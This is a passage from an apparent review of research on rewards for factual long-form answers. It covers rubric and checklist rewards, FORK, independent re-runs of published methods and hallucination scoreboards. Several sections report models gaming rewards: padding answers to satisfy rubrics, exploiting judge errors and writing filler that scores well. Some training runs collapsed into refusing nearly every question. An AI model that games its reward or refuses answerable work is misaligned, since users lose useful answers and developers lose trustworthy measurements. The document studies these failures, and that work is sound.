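| ¼ / ¼ / ½ | 68.1 / 55.2 | 77.6 / 70.4 | 94.6 |
| 0 / ⅓ / ⅔ | 43.4 / 67.9 | 64.2 / 76.1 | 49.2 |
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 36.9 / 72.4 | 63.3 / 79.3 | 36.8 |

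The model became much more cautious on LongWiki when trained with the truth score alone, and its recall there fell by almost half. Training with the checklist alone made it write more but slightly less accurately. Combining the two improved recall and precision on both sets. Li and colleagues found similar gains with the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

Recall at a fixed K counts true claims, so these tests don't show that the checklist taught the model to choose better content. A simpler reward, *FActScore* plus the number of claims, did nearly as well when both methods started from an already fine-tuned model. F1@64 on LongFact was 0.685 with the simpler reward and 0.692 with the checklist. On Factory, a harder set of questions, the simpler reward was slightly ahead, at 0.247 to 0.242. The checklist had a clearer advantage on LongWiki (0.651 to 0.610) and in the judge's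 comparisons on LongFact. In those comparisons, the checklist model beat the fine-tuned model 79.3% of the time, and the model trained with the simpler reward beat it 70.3% of the time.

One of their examples shows why a count isn't enough. When asked who the lawyer Amal Clooney is, an untrained Qwen2.5 model gave the wrong date of birth, Oxford college and American law school. The trained version got all three right, but it also wrote a much longer answer, with sections saying that she speaks at international forums and works with various organisations, which is true of many prominent lawyers.

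### Rubrics written by stronger models

Wang and colleagues, at Xiaomi and Peking University, began using rubrics in 2026 after their earlier remedies failed to restore detail. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a list of points for every question, using a reference document if there was one. A third model merged the two lists into a rubric of at most 25 points and marked a point as required if it was required in either list. Unlike Li and colleagues' checklists, these rubrics can include facts that the model being trained has never stated.

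They trained two models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a document to answer from. Let G be 1 if a judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer and 0 otherwise, and let C be rubric coverage. F is the number of supported sentences, and J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's. They compared five rewards:

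- support only: G
- support with generic terms: G + 0.1 × log(1 + F) + 0.1 × J
- support with rubric: 0.5 × G + 0.5 × C
- support with rubric and relevance: 0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × J
- rubric only: C

Wang and colleagues took the generic terms for detail and relevance from Meta's reward but replaced its factual precision with the all-or-nothing G. Their results are therefore evidence about those two terms, not about Meta's reward as a whole.

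The test sets were FACTS Grounding, LongFact and two sets of biographies, one written from memory and the other with a reference text. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. The claim count includes unsupported claims, and the fourth column is an average calculated from the results for each test set.

| Reward | Fully supported answers (%) | Coverage, all four sets | Coverage without biographies from memory | Claims per answer |
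|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21.4 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 16.0 |
| Support only | **41.2** | 0.33 | 0.43 | 11.7 |
| Support, generic terms | 30.8 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 19.9 |
| Support, rubric | 25.8 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 23.0 |
| Support, rubric, relevance | 27.3 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 24.9 |
| Rubric only | 9.7 | **0.55** | **0.71** | **36.0** |

Wang and colleagues conclude that strict support rewards and generic terms lead to conservative or incomplete answers. For Qwen, the evidence is weaker than the overall averages suggest. When only support was rewarded, about 70% of the fall in coverage came from the biographies written from memory. Coverage there fell from 0.39 to about 0.04 under every reward, including the reward for coverage alone, so the support reward is unlikely to be the cause. On the other three sets, rewarding only support reduced coverage only on FACTS Grounding, from 0.60 to 0.43.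 The generic terms raised average coverage on these three sets above the untrained model's, but less than the rubric did.

DeepSeek's results fit the conclusion much better. Under the two rewards without a rubric, about half of its answers were fully supported, but its average coverage fell from 0.36 to 0.16 and 0.22. (The paper's summary and its detailed results disagree about which figure belongs to which reward.) With support and the rubric weighted equally, half of its answers were still fully supported, and coverage rose to 0.46. Adding the rubric therefore barely reduced support for DeepSeek, while for Qwen it erased most of the gain from training on support alone.

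### Adding the rubric or multiplying by it

A developer who wants both support and coverage could multiply the support score G by the coverage score C, so that an answer with any unsupported sentence gets a reward of zero. Wang and colleagues advise against this and add the two scores instead. Suppose a full answer covers every point on the rubric and has a 35% chance of being free of unsupported sentences, while a cautious one covers half the points and has an 80% chance. Multiplying the scores gives the cautious answer the higher expected reward (0.40 against 0.35), while adding them favors the full answer (1.35 against 1.30).

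| Rule | Expected reward, full answer | Expected reward, cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Support only, G | 0.35 | **0.80** |
| Multiplied, G × C | 0.35 | **0.40** |
| Added, 0.5 × G + 0.5 × C | **0.675** | 0.65 |

Multiplying the scores narrows the gap, but the cautious answer still scores higher. Adding them puts the full answer ahead, because its coverage earns credit even if a sentence is unsupported. However, unsupported sentences after the first don't lower the score any further, and any that seem to cover a point on the rubric may raise it. The tests can't show how often this happened, because they count an answer with one unsupported sentence the same as an answer with ten.

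Wang and colleagues say that rewards which multiply the scores have the same weaknesses on unfamiliar tasks as support alone, but they give no figures for the multiplied rewards. In a creative-writing test, Qwen's win rate against a fixed model fell from 20.8% to 10.8% with support alone, and rose from 20.8% to 29.2% with support, rubric and relevance. Early in DeepSeek's training on support alone, answers shrank sharply within a few steps. The researchers then began penalising very short answers, so the published results come from a reward that already had some protection against shrinking.

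### Why Binary RAR lost less detail

These losses seem to conflict with the results for Binary RAR, which is also an all-or-nothing reward. When Chen, Asai and colleagues used it, Qwen3-8B's biographies lost most of their unsupported claims but almost none of their correct ones.

As in their earlier experiment, Wang and colleagues told their judge to reject any factual sentence without a clear supporting excerpt, even if nothing contradicted it, and they list no KL penalty among their training settings.

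The tasks also differ. Qwen's clearest loss of coverage was on FACTS Grounding, where the model is given a document and can usually find the requested content in it. In the main tests of Binary RAR, the model had to answer from memory, and the starting model was wrong so often that saying less removed mostly errors. When Wang and colleagues tested Qwen on LongFact, which also provides no document, rewarding support alone left coverage about the same.

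Chen, Asai and colleagues counted correct claims and compared whole answers, so a model could have replaced an important fact with a minor one without changing the count. A rubric would have detected this. The choice of model also matters, since DeepSeek lost far more coverage than Qwen under similar rewards, but it can't be the whole explanation because both teams trained Qwen3-4B. The most likely causes are the stricter judge and the missing KL penalty, which a developer could test by changing one at a time.

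### When models learn to satisfy the rubric

Rewarding coverage alone has the opposite effect. Qwen3-4B's answers more than doubled in length, to 36 claims, and fewer than one in ten was fully supported.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied this failure in more detail in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge model marked as satisfied. They compared that judge's decisions with those of a panel of three stronger models.

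Some of the reward came from the judge's errors. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. In many of these cases, the answer met only part of a criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required point. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

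Even with the stronger judge, the model got worse in other ways. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, the panel's ratings rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

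Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rubrics mostly reward including content. Criteria requiring something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and those requiring errors or unwanted content to be absent carried only 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list facts an answer should contain, but they can't list every way it might be wrong or tedious. During training, the model satisfied more of the presence criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the absence criteria (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and they trained only one model for each setting.

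The lower rating for factual correctness may reflect the length of the answers rather than a higher error rate. The panel's scale counts errors, giving 5 points for an answer with one or two incorrect claims and 1 point for an answer with five or more. An answer that becomes nearly three times as long will therefore lose points even if its error rate stays the same. Across checkpoints, answers that satisfied more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a larger share of them (−0.01). A patient reading the longer answer would still encounter more false statements, a problem that factual precision might not have shown at all.

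### Rewarding only sentences that are needed and correct

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, proposed a reward called FORK that combines rubric coverage with a measure of how much of the answer was worth including. A grader divides the answer into sentences and finds which ones address each rubric point. The sentences that address a point split one credit equally. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for the answer. The grader also decides whether each sentence is factually correct.

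Precision, P, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. Unlike factual precision, it gives no credit for filler. If R is rubric coverage, the reward is

(1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1, this is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage. A higher β gives more weight to coverage.

Suppose a rubric has three points and an answer has five correct sentences. One sentence covers two of the points, two sentences both make the third point, and two are filler. The sentences' credits are 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. At a threshold of 0.5, three of the five sentences are necessary, so P is 0.6, R is 1 and the reward is 0.75. If the model deletes the filler and one of the two sentences that make the same point, both remaining sentences are necessary and the reward rises to 1. A reward for coverage alone would give both versions 1. At a threshold of 1, the grader would classify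 both sentences that make the third point as unnecessary, even though the answer needs one of them.

Ryu and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model on the same collection of medical questions. GPT-5.4 rated the answers from 1 to 7 and compared them with the untrained model's.

| Measure | Untrained | Coverage only | FORK, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric coverage (%) | 22.6 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
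| Necessary and correct sentences (%) | 46.6 | 25.5 | 53.2 |
| Length (characters) | 2,432 | 9,195 | 3,533 |
| Completeness rating | 4.83 | 5.34 | 5.73 |
| Factual correctness rating | 4.90 | 3.77 | 4.81 |
| Conciseness rating | 5.58 | 1.14 | 4.49 |
| Win rate against the untrained model (%) | – | 3.1 | 68.0 |

FORK kept most of the gain in coverage and avoided nearly all of the damage to factual correctness. In one example of what it avoided, a user asked whether allergies cause coughing. The model trained on coverage alone answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen, then started the answer again several times. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, FORK's win rate was 74.1%, compared with 7.1% for coverage alone. (The abstract compares FORK with 10.6% and 22.1% instead, but those figures belong to a method that adds new criteria to the rubric during training.)

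Simpler changes had mixed results. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, for necessity and factual correctness, raised the win rate only from 3.1% to 4.3%, probably because the other criteria outweighed them. Replacing the rubric score with a judge's overall preference gave a win rate of 65.4% but coverage of only 27.5%, so FORK's advantage over this judge is mostly in how much of the rubric it covers. When Ryu and colleagues set β to 1.25, coverage rose to 35.8%, as high as with the coverage reward, and 49.0% of sentences were still necessary and correct.

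The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues tried a version of FORK that used precision criteria written for each question before training. It won 20.7% of comparisons under instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues to watch for padding and count false claims, but 88.6% under another set. FORK itself won more than half under both, so its improvement over the untrained model is better supported than its ranking among similar methods.

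FORK also discourages true and relevant statements that the rubric's writers overlooked, since a sentence that addresses no listed point can't count as necessary. Li and colleagues' reward, by contrast, scores statements outside the checklist only on whether they are likely to be true. Developers using FORK therefore need more complete rubrics. FORK is also better suited to making answers fuller than to making them more accurate, since the model trained with it was rated no higher for factual correctness than the untrained model.

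## Independent re-runs of published methods

The researchers who proposed each method measured most of the gains in the last four sections themselves. They often scored their models with a checker much like the one in the reward, and each team chose its own starting models and questions. Outside researchers can compare the methods more fairly by retraining the models and testing them all the same way.

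In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues did this for five methods:

- the reward for precision, detail and relevance from Chen and colleagues at Meta
- *FLAME*, which uses DPO on pairs ranked by factual precision
- FactAlign, which Huang and Chen published in 2024, and which learns from answers and sentences labelled as good or bad
- KnowRL, a reinforcement learning method for short questions with a reward for refusing
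- FAITH, which Dong and colleagues published in 2026, and which adds to each prompt an estimate of whether the model knows the answer

The researchers first tried to repeat each experiment in its original setup. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and gave all five versions the same test questions.

### Repeating the original experiments

The re-runs did not fully reproduce any of the published results. The table compares the gains for four of the methods, in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

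| Method | Measure | Published | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography precision, compared with standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | F1@100 on LongFact, after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| Meta's reward | Biography precision | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| Meta's reward | Supported claims per biography | +4.5 claims | −1.2 claims |
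| FAITH, without its retrieval stage | Precision on questions it was estimated to know | +1.2 | +0.3 |

When Amatya and colleagues re-ran FLAME, it kept about half of its reported advantage in precision, mainly because standard DPO made the comparison model worse. Standard DPO lowered biography precision from 53.9% to 51.6%, while FLAME's version lowered it only from 54.6% to 54.2%. The re-run did not support the claim that FLAME improves accuracy without reducing helpfulness. However, Amatya and colleagues had to use different reward models and a newer judge, and they could not tell how much these changes contributed to the lower win rate.

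FactAlign did better in a test of the model that Huang and Chen had released than in the retrained version in the table. The released model made 32.4 supported claims per answer, compared with 30.5 for its starting model, and 12.0 unsupported ones, compared with 14.7. The retrained version used a smaller model and left out general preference data that the original training had included.

Amatya and colleagues re-ran Meta's method on a much smaller scale. They trained for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, and they trained only an adapter (a small set of added parameters), whereas Chen and colleagues had adjusted the whole model. They also kept Meta's learning rate, which was a tenth of the rate they used for their main KnowRL adapter. The average reward rose only from 0.704 over the first 80 steps to 0.718 over the last 80, so the model had learned very little.

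Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about differences between the papers and the released materials, but only the FAITH team had replied at the time of writing. They supplied missing data for the retrieval stage and confirmed that they had lost one of its configuration files. The data arrived too late for the re-run, so the table compares FAITH without that stage. The full published system had gained about 10 points.

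### Five methods on one model

For the common test, Amatya and colleagues used 495 biography prompts and 253 fact-seeking everyday instructions from the Alpaca-Fact set. They scored the answers with VeriScore, then scored them again, giving credit only for relevant claims.

| Training | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: precision, before → after filtering (%) | Alpaca-Fact: supported claims | Alpaca-Fact: precision, before → after filtering (%) |
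|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 35.1 → 28.3 | 19.9 | 61.8 → 49.1 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8 → 29.4 | 18.2 | 62.1 → 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3 → 28.4 | 18.1 | 59.8 → 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1 → 23.7 | 20.8 | 58.2 → 47.1 |
| Meta's reward | 10.1 | 34.2 → 30.1 | 17.6 | 62.4 → 47.1 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4 → 37.2 | 0.1 | 10.1 → 9.7 |

Before filtering, no method was significantly better than the untrained model. After filtering, FAITH had significantly higher precision on biographies, but only because their average length had fallen from 274 words to three. Meta's reward also produced a small but significant gain in F1@K on biographies, from 0.325 to 0.342, but this gain disappeared with a slightly higher K.

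FAITH's model learned to give short answers before reinforcement learning, when it was trained on the short reference answers to quiz questions. The reward did not encourage longer answers, because it accepted any answer contained in the reference. The model also never learned to abstain in the original set-up. It refused almost none of the test questions, even though, by FAITH's own estimates, between 17% and 56% of them were beyond its knowledge.

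Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward gave the untrained model's answers higher scores than those of the model trained with FLAME. Meta's reward gave the highest scores to the model trained on it, but only because the other models did not use the required format and received −1. The researchers conclude that these rewards can give high scores for length, format or brevity instead of factuality.

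### Filler claims and the relevance term

About two fifths of the long answers from each method except FAITH, whose answers were very short, contained at least one filler claim. Meta's reward rose with the number of such claims. In one example, a model trained on the reward without its relevance term was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It responded that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the factual part of the reward.

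An average biography from the re-run has about 10 supported claims out of 25 and would earn roughly 0.38, or 0.48 with the relevance bonus. Changing the subject can therefore earn almost twice as much as attempting the biography.

This shows that the reward has a loophole, but the re-run gives little evidence that the model learned to exploit it during training. On biographies, 36% of the answers from the model trained with Meta's reward contained filler, the lowest share among the methods that answered at length. On Alpaca-Fact, it did worse than the others, with about a quarter of its supported claims irrelevant, compared with a fifth for the untrained model. The filter probably exaggerates both figures. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of claims by hand, they agreed with 99% of the language model's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones.

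Amatya and colleagues had left the relevance term out of their first run, by mistake or necessity, so they trained again with the full reward, which let them compare the two runs. The judge preferred the new model's answers about a third of the time, which added about 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3. The table below shows results on short questions and includes the model after supervised fine-tuning alone for comparison. Each entry gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

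| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 / 81.2 / 15.4 | 41.6 / 10.8 / 47.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.4 / 41.6 / 53.0 | 23.6 / 36.5 / 39.9 |
| Reward without relevance term | 5.3 / 40.1 / 54.6 | 23.7 / 35.5 / 40.8 |
| Full reward | 5.2 / 41.4 / 53.4 | 23.1 / 36.8 / 40.1 |

Neither the relevance term nor the rest of the reward made a significant difference. Nearly all the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to write long answers in a new format. The 18-point loss on TruthfulQA is therefore not evidence against the reward.

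On SimpleQA, the fine-tuned model guessed far more often. Its rate of correct answers rose by 2 percentage points and its rate of wrong answers by 38, yet its harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions rose from 5.7% to 6.8%. Under the +1/0/−1 rule, its score would have fallen from −12 to −48 points per 100 questions.

The relevance term could have a large effect even if it makes up little of the average reward, because GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. In Meta's own longer runs, adding the term to the precision reward raised the win rate by 10.9 points.

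### KnowRL and the meaning of "accuracy"

Models that reason at length often hallucinate, and Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, attribute this partly to rewards that judge only the final outcome. They added a check on the facts in the model's reasoning. The reward for the answer itself is +2 if it is correct, +1 for a refusal and −1 if it is wrong. With a chance p of being right, answering earns 3p − 1 on average, so the model should refuse whenever p is below two thirds. (Wrong answers also earn some credit for true statements in the reasoning, which lowers the threshold a little.)

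A threshold this high encourages the model to refuse hard questions. In four of the five training runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model refused 97% to 100% of questions by the end. These runs either skipped the initial supervised stage or used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper. Fixing an error in the fact checker's input did not help.

The run that followed the paper did not collapse, and its refusal rate stayed near 0.2%. That matches the original report, but the average reward was only −0.64, compared with about −0.1 in the original. The model may have kept answering because it refused too rarely for GRPO to reinforce refusals, much as KARL's model did after a first stage with only binary rewards.

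The model that Ren and colleagues released behaves very differently. These are its results on 500 SimpleQA questions.

| Model | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before KnowRL | 9 | 51 | 440 | 2.0% |
| After KnowRL | 2 | 465 | 33 | 5.7% |

The published accuracy rose from 1.92% to 4.56%, and accuracy rose similarly in the re-run. But this measure leaves out refusals, and the trained model gave fewer correct answers than it had before training. Only two of its 35 attempts were correct, so the higher percentage is also weak evidence that the model had become better at choosing which questions to attempt.

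The refusals were mostly sensible, since the model avoided 407 wrong answers and lost seven correct ones. A developer might well prefer this model for questions this hard, but its higher accuracy does not reflect a gain in knowledge.

### Calibration-aware generation

Researchers at Peking University and Microsoft Research re-implemented Meta's reward and Binary RAR to compare both with their own method, calibration-aware generation. *Only Say What You Know* describes this method, in which a model reasons freely but bases its answer only on the reasoning it estimates to be reliable.

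The training examples come from the model's own reasoning:

1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning. A step counts as reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, and thresholds of about 0.4 to 0.5 worked best.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, keeping what comes from reliable steps, removing or softening what comes from unreliable ones, and adding nothing new.
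4. The model trains on the reasoning, the reliability labels and the rewritten answer together.

After training, the model writes the labels itself and needs no checker. In a sample of 1,000 training answers, rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. For smaller models, the researchers added a second stage in which a larger trained model guides the smaller one's word choices.

Each label covers a whole step, so it doesn't distinguish between the claims within it. If one of three claims in a step is true, a threshold of 0.4 marks the step as unreliable, and the true claim may disappear from the answer. A step with two true claims and three unsupported ones passes with all five claims.

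Both the labels and the rewritten answers contributed to the results. With Qwen3-14B, training on the rewritten answers without labels raised average F1@K over five test sets from 67.5 to 69.7. Training on the original answers with labels raised it to 68.0, and training on the rewritten answers with labels raised it to 73.1. Changing reliable labels to unreliable ones made the trained model's answers shorter, and the opposite change made them longer.

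The next table compares this method with the two rewards, using averages over the same five test sets. Recall is calculated as in F1@K.

| Model | Training | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| | Meta-style reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| | Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| | Calibration-aware, first stage | **70.8** | 73.1 | 69.1 |
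| | Calibration-aware, both stages | 69.7 | 76.8 | **70.6** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| | Meta-style reward | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| | Binary RAR | 62.6 | **81.0** | 68.1 |
| | Calibration-aware, first stage | **70.4** | 79.0 | **71.8** |

On all five models in the study, the first stage alone gave higher precision and lower recall than either reward. Its precision was 7 to 11 points above that of the more precise of the two rewards. Teaching the model to answer or refuse did far worse, cutting Llama's F1@K from 61.5 to 24.2, because an answer with no supported claims scores zero.

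The recall figures may understate the loss of content. For the three Qwen models, calibration-aware training shortened the final answers by 56% to 63%. Because recall is capped, a long answer can lose many supported claims without a penalty. With K = 20, for example, an answer with 40 supported claims out of 60 has an F1@K of 0.80, while one with half as many supported claims, 20 out of 24, scores 0.91. A separate comparison of chatbot answers favoured the new method, but the criteria were fluency, coherence and accuracy, not completeness.

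The comparison also comes from researchers promoting their own method, and their versions of the rival rewards produced different results from the originals. Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies from about 24% to 54% in the original experiments, but in the re-implementation precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. The appendix gives the formulas for both rewards but not the strength of the KL penalty or the number of training steps, so other researchers can't easily find the cause of the difference.

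The Meta-style reward also differs from the one Chen and colleagues recommend. It uses precision without the extra 1 in the denominator, and it includes the detail term, which they left out of their main model. The results are reasonable evidence that calibration-aware generation improves precision over the untrained models, but much weaker evidence that it is better than well-tuned versions of competing methods.

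### What a smaller re-run can refute

A short training run can't show that a longer one would fail. Amatya and colleagues say this about Meta's method, and they predicted before testing that their gain would be far smaller than the published one. Their model's reward had hardly changed, so we would expect no improvement in precision even if the original result is entirely correct.

Some of their findings don't depend on the training budget. They tested KnowRL's released model directly, so its 93% refusal rate can't result from a poor re-run. The high score for the answer about garden designers follows from the reward's formula, although only a longer run could show how often a model learns to exploit the formula.

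The results on the common model show that none of the five methods produced a clear, robust improvement when outsiders applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with modest resources, which is useful to a developer in the same position. But each method had only one training run, so it's unclear how much chance affected the results, and the adaptations may have removed part of what makes a method work. For instance, FLAME is meant to train a model on its own answers to factual questions, but in the common test Llama-3.1-8B was trained on answers from people and the much larger Llama-2-70B instead.

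Differences in measurement make the published figures even harder to confirm or refute. Before any training, the same Llama model had a biography precision of 25.9% in Meta's tests and 35.8% in the re-run, a gap larger than most of the effects the researchers were looking for. A more decisive test of Meta's reward would be to train the whole model for the full number of steps, repeat this several times, and count the supported claims that answer the question.

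## Observation of deployed models

Amatya and colleagues knew which reward they had used to train each model they compared, but outsiders rarely know this about commercial models because developers disclose little about their training rewards. Outsiders can still question a released model and count its correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. They can see from these counts how readily the model guesses, but not which part of its training caused this.

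### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues use the SimpleQA comparison as their example of a misleading accuracy ranking. It comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (the technical report released with the model), which gives all three counts. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Correct (%) | Abstaining (%) | Wrong (%) | Correct among attempted answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
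| o4-mini | 24 | 1 | 75 | 24 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 52 | 26 | 46 |

With 1 point for each correct answer, o4-mini would keep its slight lead only if the penalty for each wrong answer were less than about 0.04 points.

GPT-5-thinking-mini was also selective about when it abstained. It attempted only 48% of the questions and got 22% of the full set right. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it attempted the same share, it would have got about 12% right. This comparison is rough because the two models don't know the same things.

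Even the more cautious model guessed too often by one common standard, which subtracts one point for each error. It scores −4 points per 100 questions under that standard, less than it would get by always abstaining.

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that o1-mini and o1-preview, two earlier models designed to reason for longer, left more questions unattempted than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. OpenAI suggested that reasoning may help a model detect when it lacks the information to answer. But reasoning alone can't be enough, because o4-mini also reasons before it answers and almost never abstained.

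### A hallucination rate that ignores correct answers

Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, which is 26% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, divides by a smaller number. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its test of factual knowledge, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score, first called the Omniscience Index and now the net score, is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore works like the three-way reward of +1, 0 and −1. The company's hallucination rate is

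wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

By this formula, GPT-5-thinking-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 26/78, or 33%, and o4-mini's would be 75/76, or 99%.

A model that never answers has a rate of 0%, the best possible. Two models can also have the same rate but differ in usefulness. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 2 wrong, and declines 18. Of the 20 questions it didn't get right, it answered 2 incorrectly, so its rate is 10%. Another model gets 10 right and 9 wrong, and declines 81, so its rate is 9/90, which is also 10%. When the first model answers, it is right about 98% of the time, compared with about 53% for the second.

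The rate can get worse when a model improves. A model with 68 correct answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions has a rate of 69%, because 22 of the 32 questions it did not answer correctly were answered wrongly. If it learned the answers to five of the questions it had declined and made no new errors, its rate would rise to 22/27, or 81%. The rate is therefore informative only alongside accuracy.

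### Leading models in November 2026

Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, and the new version has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected others. Scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on net score, with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Carbon had the second lowest, at 11%.

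Most of the remaining figures can be worked out from these. Fable 5.1 must have answered about 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly. For Carbon, the percentages of correct answers (C) and wrong answers (W) have to satisfy C − W = 54 and W = 0.11 × (100 − C), which gives about 59% and 5%. For Argon and Opus 5.5, the rankings give only upper and lower limits. For example, Argon's net score can't have been above 46, or it would have been in the top three. The third column includes partly correct answers.

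| Model | Correct (%) | Declined or partial (%) | Wrong (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59 | about 37 | about 5 | 11 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54 to 66 | 16 to 39 | 6 to 18 | 14 to 53 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | about 10 | about 22 | about 69 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48 | at least 50 | 2 to 4 | 4 | at most 46 |

Each model answered each question once. With 3,000 questions, chance could explain the two-point gap between the Claude models, but it is very unlikely to explain the eight-point gap between Carbon and Fable 5.1.

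Fable 5.1 tends to guess. When it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Per 100 questions, Carbon gave about 9 fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 and about 17 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better model for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. Fable 5.1 would be more useful to someone who checks every answer anyway.

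Argon may be too cautious. Compared with Carbon, it gave at least 10 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and at most 3 fewer wrong ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if an error does about four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The published counts don't show whether Argon knew many of the answers it withheld, which would make its caution evasive, or simply knows less than Carbon. A tester could find out by asking the declined questions again and telling the model to guess, as Chen, Asai and colleagues did after training with Binary RAR.

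### A year of changes

How cautious a company's models are can change quickly. When the test first appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that frontier models scored only slightly above zero. Anthropic led because its models had low hallucination rates, while xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. Days later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview took first place on both accuracy and the index, despite an 88% hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

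A year later, the most accurate model was Anthropic's and had a high hallucination rate, while the two models with the lowest rates were Google's. The new questions probably account for little of this reversal, because Fable 5.1 had similar hallucination rates on the old version of the test (72.6%) and the new one (about 69%).

The most accurate models are usually not the ones with the lowest hallucination rates. In the spring of 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 first for lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. No model was in the top three on both lists, and the same was true in November.

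A developer can reduce errors without giving up correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate at maximum reasoning effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. If the two models were equally accurate, Astra gave about 45% fewer wrong answers.

Anthropic's update from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 went in the other direction. On the old questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8%, about as much as correct answers did. The index score stayed level because it gives errors and correct answers equal weight. The older model would have been better for a user who gives errors more weight than correct answers.

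One would expect changes like these if a developer had altered the penalty for wrong answers, since the three-way rewards in earlier experiments had similar effects. However, differences in model size, training data or the system prompt could also affect how often a model abstains. A score can also partly reflect a model other than the one named. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Fable 5 passed 9% of the questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's score partly reflects Opus 4.8's tendency to guess.

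### What scoreboards reward

Kalai and colleagues argue that a few extra tests of uncertainty won't do much to discourage guessing unless the main scoreboards also stop rewarding it. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one ranking, partly does this. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%.

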